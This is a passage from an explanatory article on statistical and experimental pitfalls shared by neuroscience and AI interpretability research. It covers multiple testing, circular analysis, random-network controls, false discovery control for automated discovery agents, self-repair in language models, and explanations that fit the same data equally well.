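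Brain-imaging studies that correct for the number of voxels can still produce false positives by running many analyses. *Neuroplasticity in Post-Stroke Aphasia* reviewed 86 imaging studies, which each reported between 1 and 64 analyses. It found that none had corrected for the number of analyses, and it describes this omission as standard practice in cognitive neuroscience. With 64 independent tests at the 5% level, the chance of at least one false positive is 96%. Slow, expensive experiments therefore do little to prevent multiple testing, because a researcher can analyse the same dataset many times.

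### Tiny effects and similar prompts

P-values can mislead in a different way in experiments on artificial networks. A network can give the same response every time it receives the same input, so the uncertainty is mostly about whether other prompts would give similar results. A researcher can usually generate as many prompts as she wants.

With enough prompts, almost any effect becomes statistically significant. Ablating a head nearly always changes the output slightly, so the hypothesis that it has exactly no effect is almost certainly false. Suppose ablating one head lowers the score of the correct word by 0.01 on average, with a standard deviation of 1 across prompts.

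| Number of prompts | Average effect ÷ its standard error | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.1 | 0.92 |
| 10,000 | 1 | 0.32 |
| 1,000,000 | 10 | Less than 0.000001 |

The effect is equally unimportant in all three rows, but with a million prompts it would be statistically significant even after a Bonferroni correction for 2,880 tests. The researcher would do better to decide in advance how large an effect must be to matter, or to compare this effect with the effects of ablating randomly chosen heads.

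A large number of prompts can also give false confidence if the prompts resemble one another. In *The problem of pseudoreplication in neuroscientific studies*, Lazic (2010) found that 12% of the papers in one issue of *Nature Neuroscience* treated related observations, such as repeated measurements of the same animal, as independent. He suspected that another 36% did the same.

Researchers who study language models can make the same mistake with templates. If a researcher writes 10 sentence templates and fills in each one 1,000 times, she has 10,000 prompts. Suppose the results from one template have a correlation of 0.1 with each other. The number of independent prompts that would give her the same precision is

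10,000 ÷ (1 + 999 × 0.1) ≈ 99.

Likewise, a million prompts on one trained network are a sample of only one network if the researcher's claim is about how networks of that kind work. Even the five new networks in Modgil's study of fluid flow left the success rate very uncertain.

### Choosing the experiment after seeing the result

Corrections for multiple testing work only if the researcher counts all her tests, including the versions she abandoned. *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (Vaccaro, 2026) shows how much this can matter in behavioural experiments that use language models as subjects. Its example is anchoring, in which people's estimates shift towards a number they have just seen.

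One researcher simulated 2,430 versions of an anchoring experiment, varying the model, the instructions, the question, the size of the misleading number, how the model received that number, and how extreme answers were treated. The results ranged from strong anchoring to a strong effect in the opposite direction. Someone could choose three models that happened to show anchoring and present their agreement as evidence that the effect is general.

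Vaccaro thinks the danger arises when experiments take little money and time and researchers can choose among many methods. Experiments on people also leave many choices open, but recruiting participants takes money and time. Standard AI benchmarks take little of either to rerun, but their questions and scoring are fixed. An ablation study is more like her anchoring experiment, since a researcher can easily change the prompts, the replacement values and the measure of effect until a head looks important.

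Psychology had a problem with false findings even though its experiments were expensive. Vaccaro cites a large 2015 replication project in which 97% of the original studies had reported significant results, but only 36% of the replications did. Psychologists could choose which participants to exclude, when to stop collecting data and which outcome to report, even though they could not easily run an experiment fifty times.

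Her remedy is preregistration that covers the pilot work too. A researcher who tried fifteen prompts before settling on one may have done nothing wrong, but readers need to know about the other fourteen, because the researcher may have chosen the prompt that gave the expected result.

### Circular analysis

In a circular analysis, also called double dipping, a researcher uses the same data to select something and to test it. *Circular analysis in systems neuroscience* (Kriegeskorte, Simmons and colleagues, 2009) shows how large the resulting error can be, using fMRI recordings of people looking at pictures of objects. In one task they judged whether the object was animate, and in another whether it was pleasant.

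The researchers first used all the recordings to select voxels that responded differently in any two conditions. They then divided the recordings into two halves, trained a classifier on one and tested it on the other. The selection had already used the test half, so this was not a proper test on new data. The selection favoured voxels that, by chance, behaved consistently in both halves.

| What the classifier had to identify | Accuracy with voxels selected from all the data | Accuracy with independent selection |
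|---|---|---|
| The kind of object, from real recordings | Above 90% | About 75% |
| The task, from real recordings | Above 90% | Chance (50%) |
| Either one, from random numbers | Above 90% | Chance (50%) |

Circular analysis can also distort a real finding. Kriegeskorte and colleagues simulated a brain region that responded equally to conditions A and B and not at all to D. They located the region by comparing A with D, then used the same data to compare A with B. The difference between A and B was significant in 20 of 100 simulations, when a valid test would have given about 5. The region existed, but voxels in which noise had raised the response to A were more likely to be selected.

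They also examined 134 fMRI papers from 2008 in five prestigious journals and found at least one circular analysis in 57 of them (42%). Another 20 papers did not give enough detail to tell. They did not conclude that the main claims of all these papers were wrong, since some distortions may have been small and some claims may not have depended on the circular analysis.

Ranking attention heads creates the same risk. Suppose none of GPT-2 small's 144 heads affects a behaviour, but each head's measured effect on a set of 100 sentences varies by chance with a standard deviation of 1 percentage point. The largest of the 144 measured effects will typically be about 2.6 points. A researcher who reports that head's effect on the same sentences will report about 2.6 points, but its average effect on new sentences would be zero. If she uses her test prompts to choose which layer to probe or how strongly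 to steer a model, she will exaggerate her results in the same way.

*Ten common statistical mistakes to watch out for* describes a less obvious case, in which researchers find no overall change in a set of neurons and then group the neurons by their initial activity. The quiet neurons seem to become more active, and the active ones less active. This can happen by chance, because an unusually low measurement will probably be followed by a higher one. Similarly, if a model's answers vary because of sampling, a researcher who tests an intervention only on the prompts where the model scored worst may see an improvement that the intervention did not cause.

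Researchers do not always notice that they are doing this. According to *Lessons from a catalogue of 6674 brain recordings*, they may alternate for months between "preliminary" plots and "preliminary" tests until they no longer remember which came first. An interpretability researcher can go through the same cycle in an afternoon.

### When repetition makes up for a weak hypothesis

A hypothesis from a good theory is more likely to be true than one of thousands of candidates in an automated search. But a researcher who can easily run more tests may still end up with more reliable results. Whether she does depends on three quantities:

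odds that a positive result is true = prior odds × power ÷ significance level.

The prior odds are the odds, before the test, that the hypothesis is true, and the power is the probability that the test detects a real effect. Neuroscience studies often have low power because they use few subjects. Button and colleagues estimated in 2013 that the median power of the neuroscience studies they examined was about 21%. Studies with low power are likely to miss real effects, and their positive results are less trustworthy because a smaller share of them reflect real effects.

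The table compares two cases at the 5% significance level. The inputs are illustrative, since nobody has measured the prior odds in either field. The hypothesis-first study has prior odds of 1:4 and a power of 0.2, while the exploratory search has prior odds of 1:100 and a power of 0.99. Each case starts with 100 true hypotheses.

| Stage | True hypotheses that pass | False hypotheses that pass | Chance that a positive result is true |
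|---|---|---|---|
| Hypothesis-first study (100 true, 400 false) | 20 | 20 | 50% |
| Exploratory search (100 true, 10,000 false) | 99 | 500 | 17% |
| The same search after one fresh test | 98 | 25 | 80% |
| The same search after two fresh tests | 97 | 1 | 99% |

The exploratory search produces many more false positives at first, but each fresh test that a finding passes multiplies the odds that it is true by about 20. A researcher who stops after the search will be wrong about five times out of six.

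The neuroscientist can also repeat her study, though this might take months. One repetition would leave her with about 4 true hypotheses and 1 false one, so 80% would be true, the same share as after a single fresh test of the exploratory results. But she would have lost 96 of the 100 true hypotheses.

The advantage comes from high power, not from exploration. If the hypothesis-first researcher also tested her ideas on a network, with a power of 0.99, her first positive result would have an 83% chance of being true. Starting with a plausible hypothesis is still about as useful as one extra test.

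This calculation assumes that errors are independent, so a false hypothesis that passed one test is no more likely than any other false one to pass the next. The assumption fails if the tests share a flaw. For example, the researcher may generate all her prompts from the same templates, use the same faulty code each time, or rely on one sparse autoencoder whose features have misleading labels. Suppose a shared flaw caused 50 of the 500 false positives in the search. These 50 would pass every later test, so the chance that a surviving result is true would level off at about 66%, however many tests she ran.

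### Untrained networks as a control

To look for shared flaws, researchers can replace a trained network's weights with random ones, which removes any learned mechanism, and then apply their method. If they still find a learned mechanism, they are making the same kind of mistake as in the salmon analysis.

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained sparse autoencoders on language models of between 70 million and 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies of those models with random weights. A language model wrote an explanation of what activated each feature, then used the explanation to judge whether the words marked in new passages were ones that activated it. The more accurate these judgments were, the more interpretable the feature was supposed to be.

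In many settings, especially with the larger models, trained and random networks had similar scores. The scores fell to near chance only when the researchers gave each word a new random code every time it appeared. A random network can apparently preserve enough of the structure of ordinary text to produce features that are easy to explain. For example, if a word always has the same code, its effect on the activations remains recognisable after several random layers.

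Trained and random networks differed more in their features than in their scores. In random networks, a feature was usually active on only one or a few word-pieces, at every depth. In trained networks, features in later layers were active on a wider range of words, as expected of more abstract concepts. *Quantifying Feature Space Universality Across Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) also reports little similarity between the features of a trained model and those of a randomised copy. The similar scores are therefore a reason not to use the average score as evidence of learning, but they do not cast doubt on every feature. A feature that responds to the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages and in pictures would be much harder to get from a random network than a single-word feature.

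Korznikov, Galichin and Dontsov (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, kept the trained network and randomised parts of the autoencoder instead, fixing either the directions of its features or the pattern of when they were active. These restricted autoencoders did almost as well as normal ones:

| Test | Normal sparse autoencoder | Partly random one |
|---|---|---|
| How easily a feature can be explained | 0.90 | 0.87 |
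| Recognising known concepts from a few features | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Changing the model's output in a chosen way | 0.72 | 0.73 |

They also created artificial data from features they had chosen. Three of the four types of autoencoder recovered only 7–9% of these features, although they reproduced about 71% of the variation in the data. This is good evidence that the usual tests are too easy to pass. It is weaker evidence about how many real features autoencoders find in language models, because language model activations may be structured differently from the artificial data.

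*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux and colleagues, 2025) turns the comparison with random networks into a statistical test. The researcher applies her method to the trained network and to many randomised copies, then calculates

p = (1 + number of random networks that score at least as well) ÷ (1 + number of random networks).

If none of 100 random networks matches the trained one, p is 1/101, or about 0.01. Twenty random networks are enough to get below 0.05.

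Méloux and colleagues used 100 random networks to re-examine three things that researchers often probe for. The first two rows are about BERT, a language model from 2018, and the third is about Pythia 160M, a small model.

| What the probe predicts | Compared with simple guessing | Compared with random networks |
|---|---|---|
| Whether a film review is positive | Better at every layer | No layer significantly better |
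| Each word's part of speech | Better | Only the middle layers significantly better |
| The latitude and longitude of a named place | Better, even before the first layer | Clearly better in the final layers |

The probes detected real information, but much of it was already available from the words. A review that contains "terrible" is probably negative, and a probe can learn this even from a random network that passes the word along. Measuring how much the trained layers contributed therefore requires a comparison with random networks, since doing better than guessing shows only that the information is there.

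A random network cannot serve as a control for this ablation, because it cannot complete a sentence about Dallas and so has no performance to reduce. A researcher has to compare her chosen head with randomly chosen heads in the trained model instead. Random networks are also impractical with the Bonferroni correction, because she would need 57,599 of them to reach its threshold for 2,880 tests. If she instead compares the largest of her 2,880 scores with the largest from each random network, 20 networks are again enough.

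The amount of computing required depends on the method. Training another probe takes little, but Heap and colleagues had to train new sparse autoencoders for every randomised model, which would take a great deal with the largest dictionaries. Méloux and colleagues suggest options that need less computing, such as randomising one block of layers, rotating the activations at random or shuffling the labels. They expect researchers to use their framework only when claiming a finding, not while exploring.

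### Fresh prompts and other models

Holding back some of the data is the simplest protection against circular analysis, but neuroscientists lose more by it than interpretability researchers do. If an experiment has a power of 80% with all its data, setting aside half for selection reduces the power of the final test to about 50%. An interpretability researcher can keep all her original prompts and write more for the final test. A program can produce new sentences from the same templates in seconds, but these would share any flaw in the templates. Sion's sealed mazes, for example, protected the result from later choices but not from the flaw in the task. The researcher should therefore also write new templates, preferably without looking at which ones worked before.

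Testing a finding on another model is a stronger check on whether it is general, but it can take a lot of computing. A failure is also hard to interpret, because the second model may do the same task in a different way. Some networks, for example, do modular addition differently from others. The finding may still be true of the first model, so the researcher has to decide beforehand whether her claim is about one network or many.

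### Controlling false discoveries by AI agents

AI agents make these checks more urgent because they can propose and test hypotheses faster than people can read the results. *Reliable Behavior Discovery via False Discovery Rate Control* (Madras, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measured how often such agents are wrong. The agents searched for patterns in models' behaviour, such as dishes for which a text model writes a longer recipe in French than in English, or situations in which an image model draws too many right-handed people.

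The researchers tried five existing search methods. Some agents asked the model about itself, some worked through a fixed range of questions, and others chose each question based on earlier answers. None used a statistical test, so the agent judged for itself whether it had found a pattern. The researchers then checked each reported pattern with 100 new queries and estimated that at least 40% of every method's findings were false, and nearly all of the worst method's.

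They first added a separate testing stage based on e-values, which measure evidence in a way that researchers can accumulate over several tests. An e-value resembles the money a gambler has left after betting $1 that an effect exists. If there is no effect, she can expect to have at most $1 on average, so a large sum is evidence that the effect is real. If she bets again with what she has, her winnings multiply. The procedure works as follows:

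1. The agent spends half its queries searching and proposes hypotheses, up to a maximum number set in advance.
2. It tests each one on new queries and calculates a p-value.
3. It converts each p-value to an e-value with a formula fixed in advance. One option is 0.5 ÷ √p, which turns a p-value of 0.0001 into an e-value of 50.
4. It sorts the e-values from largest to smallest and finds the last rank k at which the e-value is at least (maximum number of hypotheses) ÷ (k × target rate). It reports the hypotheses down to that rank.

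With a maximum of 20 hypotheses and a target false discovery rate of 10%, a single finding needs an e-value of at least 200, while four findings need at least 50 each. The rule resembles the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, but it is valid no matter how the hypotheses are related. This matters because an agent often proposes several versions of one idea.

The testing stage reduced the false discovery rate to around the 10% target, but the agents made 36% fewer true discoveries on average with the same number of queries. Part of the loss comes from having to set the maximum number of hypotheses in advance. If a researcher allows for 100 hypotheses and the agent tests only 20, each finding needs five times as much evidence as it would with a maximum of 20.

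Madras and colleagues therefore developed a method called DISCO, which uses the number of hypotheses the agent actually tested. The guarantee would be invalid if the agent could decide how many to test after seeing which results look promising. In the standard version of DISCO, the part of the system that chooses the next hypothesis receives only a rough category for the strength of the evidence so far, not the model's answers. The system also stops testing a hypothesis once its e-value reaches a preset limit (50 in these experiments) or after a fixed number of rounds (three).

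Across five tasks, DISCO made more true discoveries on average than the other methods with the same guarantee, and its false discovery rate stayed within the target. The guarantee depends on no false hypothesis reaching the upper limit, which the researchers estimate is true about 97% of the time. DISCO did relatively poorly on the least familiar task, predicting when an image model would draw mirror images correctly.

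The team that developed the method produced these results, which concern models' behavior rather than their internal components. A researcher could use the same procedure to test claims about attention heads if she could calculate a valid p-value for each claim. Madras and colleagues also warn that a pattern may hold only for the way their system generates prompts. Their check used new queries written in the same way, so a flaw in the prompt generation could still make a false pattern look real.

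## Whether an intervention that works reveals the mechanism

An intervention's effect can hold up in every new test without showing what the component does. Suppose ablating an attention head makes a language model worse at matching verbs to subjects. The head might find the subject, pass on whether it is singular or plural, or only supply a constant signal that later components need in order to work. Hu and colleagues distinguish causal relevance, which an ablation can establish, from causal role, which it usually cannot. Even relevance is hard to judge when other components can compensate for the ablated one.

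### Components that back each other up

Suppose that either of two attention heads, P and Q, is enough for some behaviour.

| Heads ablated | Behaviour |
|---|---|
| None | Works |
| P only | Works |
| Q only | Works |
| P and Q | Fails |

A researcher who ablates two redundant heads one at a time will conclude that neither matters. Brains have similar redundancy. *Methods matter*, a primer on disabling parts of animals' brains, describes two areas that control rapid eye movements in primates, the frontal eye field and the superior colliculus. Each connects directly to the brainstem circuits that move the eyes, and electrically stimulating either one produces an eye movement. An animal that permanently loses one area has only temporary difficulty, but losing both causes a lasting deficit.

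Researchers cannot solve this by testing every group of components. A program can test every pair and triple of heads in GPT-2 small, but the model's 144 heads have 2¹⁴⁴ subsets, or about 2 × 10⁴³. At a billion tests per second, testing them all would take about 7 × 10²⁶ years.

Automated circuit discovery avoids this by deciding only once whether to keep each connection, but its result can then depend on the order in which it tests them. If the program tests P first, it deletes P, because Q still produces the behaviour. It then keeps Q, because the behaviour now fails without it. If it tests Q first, it keeps P instead. In both cases the researcher gets a circuit that works, with no sign that the network contains a second one.

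### What the complexity results prove

A cleverer search might find the right circuit without trying every subset, but many circuit discovery problems are intractable, which means that no method can solve every case in a reasonable time as networks grow. Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2024) proved this in *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, after turning researchers' questions into precise mathematical problems, such as finding the smallest part of a network that still gives the same output by itself.

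The proofs assume that no fast method exists for solving a large family of problems. They show that a fast method for finding such circuits would also solve those problems quickly. Computer scientists have looked for such a method for decades without success, and nearly all believe that none exists, but nobody has proved it.

Adolfi and colleagues also found that many of the problems remain hard even when certain properties of the network or the circuit are kept small. Many also remain hard when the researcher accepts an approximate answer but wants a guarantee of how far it is from the best one.

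These worst-case results show that any fast method would fail on some networks, but a network that has learned an orderly task might be much easier to analyze than the hardest cases. The proofs are for multilayer perceptrons, which consist of plain layers of units without attention heads, and not for transformers. Transformers contain such layers, though, so they are unlikely to be easier in the worst case.

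Some less ambitious questions remain feasible. For example, a researcher can look for a circuit that produces the behaviour and contains at least one component it needs, even if the circuit is not the smallest. She puts the 144 heads in any order and imagines adding them one at a time. The behaviour fails with no heads and works with all of them, so at some point adding a head must make it work. She tests the first 72 heads. If they are enough, she tests the first 36, and if not, the first 108. She keeps halving the range in this way, and after at most eight tests she has a sufficient set and a head whose removal breaks it. The set may also contain dozens of heads that do nothing.

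Approximate searches such as attribution patching are useful in the same limited way. After a search turns up a candidate circuit, the researcher can measure directly how well it reproduces the model's behaviour on her prompts, but it may not be the smallest circuit that does so, or the only one.

### Self-repair in language models

Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) found backup components in GPT-2 small in *Interpretability in the Wild*, one of the first detailed studies of a language model's circuits. They studied how the model completes sentences about two people, such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", where the next word should be "Mary". Across many such sentences, the model scored the correct name higher than the other 99.3% of the time. The researchers described a circuit of 26 attention heads in seven groups. One group, the three "name movers",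 takes the name that appears only once and copies it to the output.

When Wang and colleagues ablated the name movers, other heads that do not normally copy the name began to do so. A researcher who ablated each head once in the intact model would have had little reason to notice these backup heads. The circuit she found would also depend on which heads she had already ablated.

McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, found that when they ablated one attention layer of a language model, another layer compensated. This happened even in models trained without dropout, which switches units off at random and so trains the network to work with parts missing.

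Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, measured the effect on ordinary text. They first calculated each head's direct effect, the amount it adds to the score of the correct next word without going through later components. They then replaced the head's output with its output on unrelated text and compared two changes:

self-repair = change in the correct word's score − change in the head's direct effect.

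If a head contributes 0.5 and the score falls by only 0.2 when it is ablated, the self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3.

Rushing and Nanda found self-repair in many later heads across several families of models. The repair was incomplete on average, so ablating a head still did some damage. It also varied so much from one word to the next that no simple rule, such as "later heads are 70% repaired", fitted the data. Sometimes ablating a head raised the correct word's score. Researchers therefore cannot correct for self-repair by multiplying their ablation results by a standard factor.

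Some of this compensation comes from rescaling rather than from a backup. Before a model turns its final state into word scores, it divides the state by a measure of the state's size. Ablating a head often makes the state smaller, so the division leaves the other components' contributions slightly larger. Suppose the correct word has a score of 15, of which the head contributes 0.5. Without the head, the score would be 14.5. If the rescaling makes all scores 2% larger, the score becomes 14.79, and the model appears to have repaired more than half of the loss. Rushing and Nanda estimate that this rescaling may account for about 30% of the self-repair they measured.

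*Copy Suppression* (2023) describes another source of self-repair. Two heads in GPT-2 small lower the score of a name that earlier heads have promoted. When the name movers are removed, these two heads have less to suppress, so they lower the score less. They account for 39% of the self-repair in the task with Mary and John. A head that only suppresses the answer less can therefore look like one that has taken over the work of the removed heads.

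### Sudden silencing and permanent damage in songbirds

Self-repair makes a component look less important than it is, but neuroscientists have found that silencing part of a brain can make that part look more important than it is. In *Acute off-target effects of neural circuit manipulations*, Otchy, Wolff and colleagues (2015) studied two learned skills that earlier researchers had found to survive the destruction of a particular brain area. They tested what happened when they silenced the same area briefly.

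In the first experiment, rats had learned to press a lever twice, 700 milliseconds apart. When the researchers injected the motor cortex of five trained rats with a drug that silences neurons, the rats performed much worse. The researchers later destroyed the motor cortex of one of these rats. Ten days after the operation, the rat performed as well as before.

They then studied zebra finches, whose song circuits are better understood. An area called Nif excites another area, HVC, which is thought to control the timing of the song. After the researchers silenced Nif in five birds, the birds' songs were as unstructured as those of young birds just starting to learn. Another five birds lost Nif permanently. When they began singing again two days later, their songs were much the same as before the operation. The birds had not practised in between, so relearning could not explain the recovery.

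To see what happened during those two days, the researchers destroyed Nif on one side of the brain while recording from HVC. In the four birds that lost more than 80% of Nif on that side, activity in HVC dropped sharply. Some of their first songs were badly degraded, but their songs were reliably normal again by the second day, and HVC's activity during singing recovered over about three days.

Otchy and colleagues concluded that silencing Nif had disrupted HVC, which needs a certain amount of excitation but does not get the song from Nif. They call Nif's input "permissive" rather than "instructive", meaning that it does not supply information or computation that HVC cannot get elsewhere. HVC probably recovered because its neurons adjusted to the lower excitation, although they could not rule out other explanations.

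Other studies of finches show that the outcome depends on the kind of disturbance. *Holistic Motor Control of Zebra Finch Song Syllable Sequences* used 200-millisecond pulses of light to stimulate the fibres from Nif to HVC in four singing birds, and found no measurable change in the song. In *Recovery of a learned behavior despite partial restoration of neuronal dynamics*, permanently muting many of HVC's inhibitory neurons disrupted song for 30 to 90 days. The birds eventually sang much as before, but some of HVC's activity was still abnormal. Permanent damage is therefore not always a cleaner test than brief silencing, because a brain that has had months to recover may produce the behaviour in a new way.

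An artificial network's weights do not change after an ablation, so it cannot recover overnight as HVC does. But its later components, like HVC, can depend on an input staying at its usual level. Wang and colleagues found that setting a head's output to zero gave noisy results, perhaps for this reason. They instead replaced the output with its average over sentences of the same form with three unrelated names. In Otchy and colleagues' terms, this preserves much of the head's permissive role but removes its instructive role, which is to carry information about which name to give.

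An attention head in a language model may still be involved when intervening on it has only a small effect. Silencing an area of a finch's brain can have a large effect on its song without showing that the area stores or generates it.

### Several explanations that pass the same tests

Even if a researcher could avoid both mistakes, her results might fit more than one mechanism. The small network in the first section outputs 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. At least two procedures give this answer:

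| Inputs | At least one is on | Not both are on | Output if both statements are true | Only the first is on | Only the second is on | Output if either statement is true |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1, 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0, 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1, 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The procedures produce the same outputs but calculate different intermediate values, so it seems that looking inside the network should show which one it uses. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* on a network with two hidden layers of three units each, small enough to search exhaustively.

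They first found 85 circuits, parts of the network that gave the right answer on their own. For each circuit, they listed every way of labelling its units as logical operations that was consistent with the units' activations. There were about 536 labellings per circuit on average, or 45,543 in total.

Unit A in the first section's network shows how one unit can have several labels. It adds the two inputs, so its activation is 0, 1 or 2. The researcher can label A "at least one input is on" by setting a threshold between 0 and 1, or "both inputs are on" by setting it between 1 and 2. In that network she can rule out the second label, because A and B would then both mean "both inputs are on", and their labels wouldn't distinguish (0, 0) from (1, 0), which have different outputs. In a network with more units, many more labellings pass this check.

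Méloux and colleagues then started from the two procedures in the table and searched for groups of units that behaved like the procedures' intermediate steps under interchange interventions. They found 159 perfect matches, with at least one for each procedure. A researcher who had proposed only one procedure could have reported a perfect score without learning that the other would have scored just as well.

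The problem grew with the size of the network:

| Units in each hidden layer | Median number of circuit explanations | Median number of perfect matches for a procedure |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 38 | 8 |
| 5 | 910,000 | 3,700 |

No network had exactly one circuit explanation, and fewer than 2% had exactly one perfect match. Training a network on several tasks at once reduced the number of explanations, up to about four tasks, but did not narrow them to one. Choosing the simplest explanation did not either.

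This is strong evidence that the usual tests do not guarantee a unique explanation, but weaker evidence about how many rival explanations a language model's behaviour has. Many of the 85 circuits probably overlap heavily, and a task with only four possible inputs gives a researcher few chances to tell explanations apart. However, Méloux and colleagues found 3,209 working circuits in just the last few layers of a network that distinguishes handwritten 0s from 1s. They accept that large models might behave differently, but argue that somebody would have to show this.

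An intervention can also produce the predicted result through a route the network does not normally use. Suppose unit P is 1 when a feature is present and −1 when it is absent, but nothing reads P. Unit Q affects the output, but it is always 0. A researcher proposes that the network represents the feature along the direction that increases P and Q equally, and she measures a state's position along it as P + Q. She runs the network on an input without the feature and moves the state in this direction until P + Q equals 1, as it does when the feature is present. This sets P to 0 and Q to 1, so the intervention changes the output through Q, which the feature does not normally affect.

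| | P | Q | P + Q |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature present | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Feature absent | −1 | 0 | −1 |
| Feature absent, after the intervention | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The intervention changes the output by switching on Q, but neither unit normally carries the feature to the output. The researcher may therefore conclude, wrongly, that she has found where the network stores the feature. In 2023 Makelov and colleagues warned that interventions on directions in activation space can activate dormant pathways like this one. Checking each unit separately would expose the mistake here, because changing P alone doesn't affect the output and Q never varies with the feature.

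### A microprocessor as a test case

Researchers can judge a method most directly by using it on a system that somebody already understands. In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) applied neuroscience methods to the MOS 6502, the chip in the Apple I. A nearly identical chip ran Atari's early game console. They used an exact simulation with 3,510 transistors and treated three video games, *Donkey Kong*, *Space Invaders* and *Pitfall*, as the chip's behaviours. They removed each transistor in turn and checked whether each game still started.

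| Effect of removing a transistor | Number of transistors |
|---|---|
| All three games still started | 1,565 |
| No game started | 1,560 |
| One or two of the games failed to start | 385 |

Some transistors were necessary for only one game, so a researcher might conclude that those needed only for *Donkey Kong* are "*Donkey Kong* transistors". Jonas and Kording call this conclusion "grossly misleading", because the transistors carry out simple operations, such as addition, that any program can use. Suppose the chip needs a certain transistor only when a sum carries into its eighth binary digit, and only *Donkey Kong* calculates such a sum while starting. Removing that transistor would stop only *Donkey Kong*, even though the transistor's function is not specific to that game.

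The simulation was exact, so every lesion would have had the same effect if repeated, and none of these results was a false positive. The mistake comes from describing a component's role in terms of the behaviours the researcher happened to choose. Jonas and Kording think the lesions would have been more informative if they could have made the chip repeat a single operation, but in a brain it is very hard to find a behaviour that uses only one kind of computation. An interpretability researcher can choose a narrow task, such as completing sentences about Mary and John, but even that involves several operations.

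Other methods had similar limits. Grouping the transistors by their connections produced several apparent types, although the chip has only one physical type. The complete wiring diagram was still valuable because it made the simulation possible.

A method that fails on a chip might still work on a brain, because engineers designed the chip and it has much less redundancy. Lindsay therefore prefers to test neuroscience's tools on trained artificial networks, which share more of a brain's basic properties. Most such tests use data with a known answer, but she sees an advantage in not knowing how these networks work. A researcher who knows the answer may steer the analysis towards it without noticing, and examples chosen for having neat answers favour methods that find neat answers. A method would be more impressive if it led to an unexpected mechanism that a new experiment then confirmed.

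Lindsay cites a study of recurrent networks, whose activity feeds back into them. The study found that a common way of comparing two systems' representations was affected by properties unrelated to what the networks did. Certain features of how their activity changed over time were a more consistent guide to what they did.

The Transmitter's essay on the exchange between the two fields draws a pessimistic conclusion from results like these. It points out that fully understanding a circuit can require a number of interventions that grows exponentially with the number of neurons. It also cites evidence that editing weights outside the part an intervention identified as responsible can change a network's behaviour in a specific way. On this view, machine-learning researchers have adopted neuroscience's tools just as the tools' weaknesses have become clear, and neuroscientists keep using them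 mainly because they have nothing better.

The essay overstates the proofs when it calls the complexity barriers "insurmountable", because the proofs allow for many networks that are easy to analyse. Its point about locating functions is harder to rebut. If editing either of two places changes a behaviour equally well, a successful edit is poor evidence of where the network normally produces that behaviour.

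### Interventions that say more about a role

Researchers can learn more from a redundant system by combining interventions. A researcher who suspects that a head has a backup can ablate that head and retest each of the other 143 while it is still ablated. This takes only one more sweep, but it will still miss a function that three heads can each perform alone.

Ablating random groups of heads can help when a researcher does not know where to start. *Spontaneous Context Restoration* (2026), a study of how language models recover from corrupted inputs, describes ablating random sets of four, six or eight heads in eight-head layers, with three sets of each size. If two particular heads back each other up, three random sets of four have about a 50% chance of including at least one set that contains both, and three sets of six have about a 90% chance. Larger sets also remove more unrelated heads,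 so it is harder to tell which ones mattered if the model fails.

Researchers can also hold some components fixed while the others respond. Rushing and Nanda ablated a head and froze everything after it except the final rescaling, to separate the effect of the rescaling from that of the later components. Freezing components this way has no close equivalent in animals. Combined interventions have revealed backups that single ablations missed, and in a few cases have shown how the compensation works. Li and colleagues gained a similar benefit in mice by silencing one hemisphere and both hemispheres.

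Varying the strength of an intervention can help exclude side effects. Otchy and colleagues destroyed Nif with an electric current, which might itself have disturbed HVC. But the more of Nif a bird lost, the less its HVC activity resembled the activity before the operation (a correlation of −0.91). This suggests the loss of Nif caused the change, but it does not show what Nif does, because a permissive input and an instructive one could both have graded effects.

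To learn that, researchers need to predict intermediate quantities as well as the final behaviour, as Hu and colleagues recommend. Wang and colleagues did this for the name movers. They proposed that these heads attend to the right name and copy whatever they attend to. If so, a name mover should promote a name in proportion to how much it attends to that name, and should copy other names too. How much a head attended to a name did correlate with how much it promoted that name (above 0.81). In a separate test of copying, the name movers succeeded more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head. A head that only provided a permissive signal would have failed both tests.

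Otchy and colleagues also made intermediate predictions. They modelled HVC as a chain of neurons in which each group triggers the next. When they removed the input from Nif in the model, activity moved along the chain more slowly and often stopped early. They then found that real birds sang more slowly and broke off more songs after losing Nif, and that both problems faded over the following days. These findings support their account better than recovery alone, which many other accounts would also explain.

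Researchers have used such predictions to explain some components convincingly, but not yet to explain a language model's behaviour completely. Wang and colleagues tested whether their circuit was complete by removing the same heads from the circuit and from the whole model, then checking whether both changed in the same way. The circuit did better than a simpler version but failed the hardest of these tests, so the model must use something the circuit lacks.

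Researchers can measure how often their methods make such mistakes by building networks with known circuits. Tracr, a program that Lindner and colleagues released in 2023, translates a short piece of code into a transformer's weights. Those weights look unlike the weights of trained models, so for *InterpBench* Gupta and colleagues (2024) trained networks to follow a chosen circuit. With either kind of network, a researcher can count the true connections a search misses and the false ones it adds, which is impossible with GPT-2. But people design these circuits to be simple enough to write down, so Lindsay's concern about neat answers applies. A method that scores well is worth trying on an ordinary model, but it may still fail there.

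Some researchers doubt that a unique and complete explanation is necessary. When Makelov and colleagues warned about dormant pathways, Wu and colleagues replied that explanations from the method in question still allowed people to predict and control the model. Méloux and colleagues think this position is reasonable if researchers say what their explanation is for. A medical example from The Transmitter's essay fits this position. L-DOPA relieves the symptoms of Parkinson's disease by increasing dopamine levels, and a doctor can use this knowledge without knowing every circuit that dopamine affects.

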